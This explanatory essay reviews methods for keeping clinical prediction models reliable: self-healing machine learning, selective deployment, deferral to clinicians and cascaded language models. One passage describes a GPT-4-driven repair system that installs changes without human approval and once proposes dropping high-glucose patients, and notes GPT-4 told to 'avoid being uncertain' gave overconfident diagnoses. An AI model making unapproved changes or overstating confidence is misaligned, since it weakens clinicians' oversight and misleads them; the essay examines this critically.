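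The same properties can show where a model is safe to use. Liu and colleagues used them to derive simple rules that sort patients by how often a mortality model is likely to be wrong. The model's error rate was 22.4% overall, but 3.7% in the "safe region" and 52.0% in the "risk region", about the same as random guessing.

### Repairing the model

The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Healing Machine Learning* that this can make things worse if the recent data are faulty. They propose a system that works out the cause of the decline before choosing a repair.

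The system has four stages: monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. When a statistical test detects a drop in performance, the language model GPT-4 receives summary statistics for each feature before and after the drop, along with the monitored model's accuracy for different groups of patients. GPT-4 lists possible causes and then possible repairs, such as removing suspect records or training a separate model for one group. The system tests each repair on recent data and applies the one that scores best, provided it scores better than making no change. In one example, GPT-4 identified errors in the data from negative insulin values, which are impossible.

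Rauba and colleagues simulated a diabetes prediction task in which the link between patients' data and diabetes suddenly changed and some of the values became corrupted. With 5% of the values corrupted in two columns, the self-healing system reached 93% accuracy. The best of four standard approaches, including retraining, reached 71%, and a model left unchanged reached 44%. With eight corrupted columns, the self-healing system reached 68% and the best standard approach reached 54%.

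The comparison shows that cleaning the data before retraining helps, but not that the cleaning requires a language model, because none of the four standard approaches removed corrupted values. A simple rule that rejects negative insulin values would have caught some of the errors, and DC-Check already recommends such limits.

The diagnoses were also less cautious than van der Schaar's ideal of a model that knows what it doesn't know. The prompts told GPT-4 to "avoid being uncertain". In one example, it wrote that it was "extremely confident" that each of eight features had shifted and might have caused the failure, although the average age had only moved from 49.7 to 49.9. When it then had to divide 100% between the eight, it gave each 12.5%, as it would if it had no idea which was responsible. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably diagnose better, but it would still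 be a mistake to tell them to sound confident.

Rauba and colleagues want to maintain performance "without constant human intervention", and their algorithm installs the winning repair without asking a person to approve it. This fits the fourth pillar of Reality-centric AI, on models that adapt in use, but conflicts with the sixth, on human control.

One of GPT-4's suggestions shows why a human check matters. It proposed removing people with a fasting glucose above 154 because these values could be outliers or errors. Doctors diagnose diabetes from 126 mg/dL, so these people are among the most important for training a diabetes model. If the recent data include few of them, a repair that drops them could still score well on average, but a clinician would probably reject it immediately.

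Waiting for approval also has a drawback. In the simulation, the unrepaired model was right only 44% of the time, so a hospital would have to switch it off until someone had reviewed the repair. A reasonable compromise might be to let the system diagnose the problem and test repairs by itself, but have a person approve the final step. The diagnoses make this easier, since a clinician can judge a claim about negative insulin values much faster than a new set of model parameters. The system might not need approval each time it rejects impossible values, but it should need approval to drop a group of patients.

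The van der Schaar Lab has done related work on keeping experts involved. It describes a 2025 tool, CliMB-DC, that combines experts' input with language models to prepare messy health data for machine learning. The tool helps a team build a model, which is a different task from approving repairs to one already in use.

### From checklist to hospital

DC-Check turns all this into three questions for a team whose model is in use. The first is whether the team is monitoring the model. Seedat and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy where outcomes are available and otherwise comparing incoming data with the training data. The team must choose the period over which to compare, and gradual changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. The second question is whether the team can respond when the data shift, which means deciding when to retrain, how often, and where to get new labelled data. The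 third is whether the team has added tools that help people judge when to trust the model, such as uncertainty estimates and the detection of out-of-distribution cases. The questions are useful prompts, but none of them covers who must approve a changed model.

None of the papers on Data-SUITE, DAGnosis, shift attribution or self-healing reports a prospective test, in which a hospital runs the method on new patients as they arrive. The closest evidence from live care is an older paper on a different system, *CPAS* by Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), which forecast demand for intensive-care beds during the first wave of COVID-19. They write that they worked with NHS Digital, which ran the health service's data systems, to deploy it at hospitals and across regions of the UK. However, the title of the NHS Digital announcement they cite refers to the start of trials.

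CPAS could not predict the effect of the next lockdown rule from past data, so it let users enter their own assumptions about how much people would move around and showed a forecast for each scenario. It also retrained all its models every day, as soon as new patient data arrived, and put them into use a few hours later. It tested each new model on patients kept out of training and displayed the results on a dashboard. Qian and colleagues don't mention anyone approving the new models. Daily approval would have been a burden in a pandemic, but the models also predicted individual patients' risks, which clinicians could use to plan treatment.

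The forecasts included estimates of their uncertainty. In an example that Qian and colleagues call illustrative, a London hospital wanted to know on 23 March 2020 how many more intensive-care patients to expect. CPAS forecast 35 by mid-April, with a range of 20 to 50. The hospital's managers decided to convert general wards and probably not to transfer patients elsewhere. The hospital admitted 42 patients, which was within the range. One such result is weak evidence that the ranges are reliable, and the paper doesn't report how often admissions fell within them across hospitals.

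Qian and colleagues report the average error of CPAS's forecasts in tests on stored data. For daily COVID-19 admissions across the hospitals in the data, the error over the following week was about 14 patients for forecasts made on 23 March and 46 for those made a week later, at the peak. The error tripled partly, no doubt, because admissions were rising. A standard epidemic model did much worse, with errors of 63 and 325. The paper gives no results from the live dashboard, so it is unclear whether the monitoring ever caught a failing model.

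## When the model should leave the decision to a clinician

A hospital that finds its model unreliable for some patients can have clinicians decide those cases and keep using the model for patients where it works. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, including van der Schaar, discuss how to tell these two groups of patients apart in *Generalization* (2024), a short comment in npj Digital Medicine.

They judge responsible use by whether people can trust the model's prediction for the particular patient. If researchers have tested the model on similar patients, its accuracy on them is a reason to trust the prediction. If the patient is unfamiliar, or the case is ambiguous or inherently difficult, the model has to signal that its prediction may be wrong. Whether a model is fit to use can therefore vary from patient to patient, whatever its average accuracy.

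### Choosing which cases to defer

A hospital can select cases by their data or by the model's own uncertainty.

Selecting by data means fixing in advance which cases the model may handle. The hospital that predicts length of stay might bar its model from assessing children, or patients with more than three missing values in their records. Such a rule works even if the model is badly overconfident, because it doesn't depend on the model's output. Developers can also apply such criteria before training, by removing mislabelled or noisy records. Goetz and colleagues note that researchers already leave out records with "too many" missing values, but that they usually choose the cut-off at their own discretion and it varies greatly between studies.

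Selecting by uncertainty means running the model on everyone and deferring a case when, for example, the range around the prediction is wider than a set limit. This can catch patients whom no rule anticipated, which is useful because a model may fail on a less familiar group than one sex or age band, such as older women with two particular illnesses. Out-of-distribution detectors fall between the two approaches because they flag unusual records before anyone relies on a prediction.

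Goetz and colleagues recognise that this has a weakness, because the method that estimates uncertainty can fail on the same unfamiliar patients as the prediction model. A hospital would then get wrong answers without warning for the patients who most needed the warning. The researchers therefore advise against relying on the model's uncertainty alone in medium- and high-risk uses, and want a human in the loop wherever the outcome directly affects a patient. That covers most clinical predictions, so following their advice would lose some of the time that selective prediction could save.

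### A breast cancer model for women only

Selective deployment applies the same idea to whole groups of patients. The comment's example is a model van der Schaar's group built to predict how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. The researchers trained it on the records of almost a million women and no men. About one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women who do, and the disease differs between the sexes, partly because of hormones. Goetz and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate for men, but they give no measurement.

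Suppose a model predicts well for women but poorly for men. Its developers could wait until it works equally well for everyone, which would deny women a useful tool in the meantime. They could release it for everyone now and risk harming men with poor predictions. Or they could release it for women and leave men's predictions to clinicians.

Goetz and colleagues find ethical problems with the first two options, but they do not advocate the third, selective deployment, as such. They say they want the debate to be better informed technically, and they describe selective deployment as a possible interim solution when both alternatives would be unethical.

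Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, do take a side. (Robert Vandersluis, who works at the drug company GSK, is also a co-author of the comment.) They argue that releasing the model for women only was the right choice, for four reasons:

- Women with breast cancer urgently need the help.
- Men are no worse off than they were before the model existed.
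- A model hurried out for both sexes on sparse male data could have harmed men, and might also have become less accurate for women.
- Withholding benefits from a large number of women so that a small number of men do not fall behind would sacrifice too much welfare for equality. Philosophers call this "levelling down".

The argument is convincing if the model would do men more harm than good, but nobody has established that here. A model can be less accurate for men than for women and still be more accurate than the doctor who would otherwise make the prediction. In that case, some men would die because they were excluded. Vandersluis and Savulescu put the number of new breast cancer cases in the United States at 300,000 a year, which implies about 3,000 men. That may be too few to train a good model, but testing an existing one takes far fewer patients. A few hundred old records of male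 patients might be enough to learn whether the exclusion protects them.

Their harder case is melanoma, a skin cancer about thirty times rarer in dark-skinned patients than in light-skinned ones. Google published results for a skin-disease model in 2020 and used it in an app, DermAssist, the following year. The darkest of six skin types appeared in 46 of the 16,530 cases used for training and one of the 4,146 used for validation. Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but there is no public information on how well the app works for dark-skinned users.

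Data on dark-skinned patients are sparse, as are data on men with breast cancer, but men as a group have not suffered the injustices in medicine that dark-skinned patients have. Goetz and colleagues likewise warn that a selection method that keeps excluding people from marginalised groups can entrench the disadvantage that kept them out of the data.

Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that past injustice is a reason to give dark-skinned patients priority, but not absolute priority. If the app causes many false alarms but also sends more dark-skinned patients to a specialist in time, they would release it to everyone and tell each group how accurate it is for them. If it does dark-skinned patients more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned patients while developers urgently gather more data. They would also want developers to be open about the exclusion,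 and they would want excluded patients to have easier, subsidised access to doctors. If developers cannot reliably tell which patients to exclude, they think the release should be delayed.

They admit this could backfire, because a company could build the cheaper version for the majority and make only a vague promise to build one for everyone else. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it. Such checks are probably essential. Google was worth $1.5 trillion when they wrote, and they acknowledge that it could presumably have paid for more representative data.

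Goetz and colleagues want an expert clinician to see the excluded patients, so that they receive "an equivalent standard of care". Taken literally, this is hard to achieve. If expert clinicians could already predict outcomes for men as well as the model does for women, women would gain little from the model except speed. If the model is better than the experts, deferred patients get worse predictions than the patients who still have the model. A hospital can more realistically promise that nobody's care will get worse, and then try to close the gap.

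### How many errors deferral prevents

Deferral prevents errors only if clinicians do better than the model on the deferred cases. In an invented example, a model errs on 80 of 1,000 patients. The hospital defers to clinicians on the 200 patients about whom the model is least certain. The model would have got 48 of these wrong, which leaves 32 errors among the 800 patients it still handles.

If clinicians err on 15% of the deferred cases, they make 30 errors and the total falls from 80 to 62. If they err on 30%, they make 60 and the total rises to 92.

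The selection in this example is good because the deferred fifth of patients contains three-fifths of the model's errors. Deferral can still do harm, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for clinicians.

The number of deferred cases matters too. Suppose that 36 of the 48 errors fall among the 100 patients the model is least certain about, and the other 12 among the next 100.

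| Patients deferred | Model's remaining errors | Total errors if clinicians err on 15% | Total errors if clinicians err on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 44 | 59 | 74 |
| 200 | 32 | 62 | 92 |

Deferring the 100 patients with the most uncertain predictions reduces errors even when clinicians err on 30% of them, because the model would have erred on 36%. Deferring the next 100 increases errors in both columns, because the model errs on only 12% of those. The hospital should stop deferring at the point where the model becomes more accurate than its clinicians. It can't find that point from the model's uncertainty alone, so it also has to measure how often its clinicians err on the uncertain cases.

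Deferral is a good response to epistemic uncertainty, because a specialist may know what the model has not learned. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, the specialist may be guessing too, unless she can get information that is missing from the records.

An alternative to deferral is to combine the clinician's judgement with the model's. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes a 2025 study in which Felipe Yáñez and colleagues combined human and machine judgements, weighting each by its stated confidence. Including people improved the decisions even in areas where the machine was much stronger. This suggests that a clinician who is less accurate than the model can still contribute, provided she tends to be confident when she is right. However, she would have to judge every case, which takes more of her time than deferral.

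Some decisions can't be made by applying a threshold. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a physician considering whether it is appropriate to document possible domestic abuse. A model might estimate the probability that an injury was deliberate, but the physician would still have to weigh what a written record could do to the patient. Such decisions should go to a clinician even when the model's estimate has very little uncertainty.

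### Clinicians who trust the model too much

The arithmetic assumes that clinicians form their own view of the deferred cases. But in the Lahore trial and Jabbour's study, both of which Bihorac describes, flawed AI output made clinicians less accurate. If a deferred case arrives with the model's doubtful answer attached, the clinician may adopt it. A hospital could reduce this risk by hiding the model's answer until the clinician has recorded her own.

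The cases the model keeps are a harder problem. In the example, the model errs on 32 of these 800 cases, so a clinician who checks them all will find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25 and may well stop looking carefully. She may also assume that a prediction without a warning is safe. This weakens the call by Goetz and colleagues for a human in the loop, because a reassured clinician is most likely to miss the same errors that the uncertainty method misses.

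In a 2026 comment in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement alone is not meaningful oversight. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: clinicians must know how the system works, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able to step in when necessary. They want hospitals to build in these conditions at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

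A clinician who takes on deferred cases would need to know, for example, that the developers trained the model only on women. The time these cases take is easy to underestimate. At ten minutes each, 200 cases take about 33 hours, and a clinician who has only ten hours will have to rush or fall back on the model. Authority and the ability to intervene matter most when a system acts by itself, for example by placing an order before anyone has read the warning.

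The conditions are sensible minimum requirements, but meeting them doesn't guarantee good decisions. Flawed suggestions misled the physicians in Lahore even though they had training and were free to ignore the AI. A hospital therefore needs to measure the accuracy of clinicians and model together in routine practice.

### Language models that pass questions on

A language model can write a fluent answer to almost any question, so its uncertainty is harder to see than that of a model that predicts a number. The subtitle of the van der Schaar Lab's post "The Wisdom of Uncertainty" recommends saying "I don't know" and asking better questions. The lab's tests suggest that language models do neither reliably. Its VivaBench benchmark has more than 1,700 cases in which a model must ask questions and order tests before it makes a diagnosis. The van der Schaar Lab (2025) reports in an overview of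 its NeurIPS work that leading models did much worse when information was incomplete or still arriving. They often fixed on their first hypothesis or settled on a diagnosis too early.

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), by Claudio Fanconi and van der Schaar, sets out a procedure for passing on difficult questions. A small, cheap model answers first, a larger one takes over if the first answer looks doubtful, and a human expert is the last resort. It works as follows:

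1. The small model answers the question.
2. The system asks a model, either the small one or the large one, whether the answer is correct. It compares the probabilities of the replies "yes" and "no" and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
3. A statistical model fitted to about 100 questions with known answers turns this score into a confidence, meaning the estimated chance that the answer is correct, and an uncertainty, meaning how imprecise that estimate is.
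4. If the confidence is high and the uncertainty is low, the system gives the small model's answer. If the confidence is low, the larger model answers instead. If the uncertainty about the chosen model's answer is too high, the question goes to a human.

In the last step, as Fanconi and van der Schaar describe it on their conference poster, the larger model's answer has to meet a limit on uncertainty but no minimum confidence. The system could therefore give an answer with only a 50% chance of being correct, as long as the uncertainty in that estimate was low. A doctor would presumably want to see such a question herself.

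The system sets its thresholds by trying to minimise

risk = P(it gives a wrong answer) + *λ*c × expected computing cost + *λ*a × P(it refers the question to a human).

In the experiments, *λ*a was 0.1, so ten referrals counted as much as one wrong answer. Ignoring computation, a referral is then worthwhile when the chance of a wrong answer is above 10%. But the formula has no term for human error, and in the simulation the human is always right. If experts erred on 15% of the referred questions, this threshold would rise to 25%. A hospital that used the published formula would refer too many cases, for the same reason that deferring the second hundred patients was a mistake in the earlier example.

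Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the procedure on multiple-choice questions, using four pairs of small open models. They first measured how much accuracy the system gained per unit of extra computation, compared with a random mix of the two models. For a pair of Llama models in which the larger one checked the answers, this gain was 118% higher than the random mix's on easy school science questions and 38% higher on harder ones.

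There was no clear benefit on medical questions. For MedQA, which uses American medical licensing questions, the paper gives the difference as +5.6% in one place and −6.6% in another, both with a standard error of 9.7 points. For MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, it was −3.7%. With the other three pairs of models, 47 of the 48 calibrated results on medical questions were negative, though many were within the margin of error. At the same cost, a hospital would have done about as well or better by choosing at random which questions to send to the larger model.

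They then ran the whole system, including the human, on 1,000 questions from each set while it adjusted its thresholds. On three of the four sets, including MedMCQA, its total risk was lower than that of either model with a human as backup. On MedQA the gain was unclear, which they attributed to poor confidence estimates. The lab's overview is more positive, saying the system improved accuracy and efficiency across general and medical questions. The June 2025 version of the paper supports this for school science, but only partly for medicine.

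The system also learns only from the questions it refers to a human. If it confidently gives a wrong answer, nobody corrects it, so it doesn't learn to be more cautious. A hospital could fix this by having clinicians check a random sample of the answers the system would otherwise give without review.

Better confidence estimates would help more than better thresholds. A common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that this fails when an overconfident model gives the same wrong answer every time. They add a measure of how much different models disagree, and MIT News reports that the combination was consistently better at identifying unreliable predictions. This fits the school science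 results, where the small model gained little or nothing from checking its own answers but a lot from having the larger model check them. The two models in each pair came from the same family, so they may share some mistakes, and a checker from another developer might do better.

Sometimes a patient's data are too limited for anyone to make a definite diagnosis. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) write that language models often fail to recognise these cases. They discuss ConfiDx, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise them. Passing such a case to a clinician doesn't help if she only has the same incomplete record. The van der Schaar Lab's ACTMED system instead suggests the test that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, taking account of limited resources. The clinician reviews each suggestion and decides whether to order the test.
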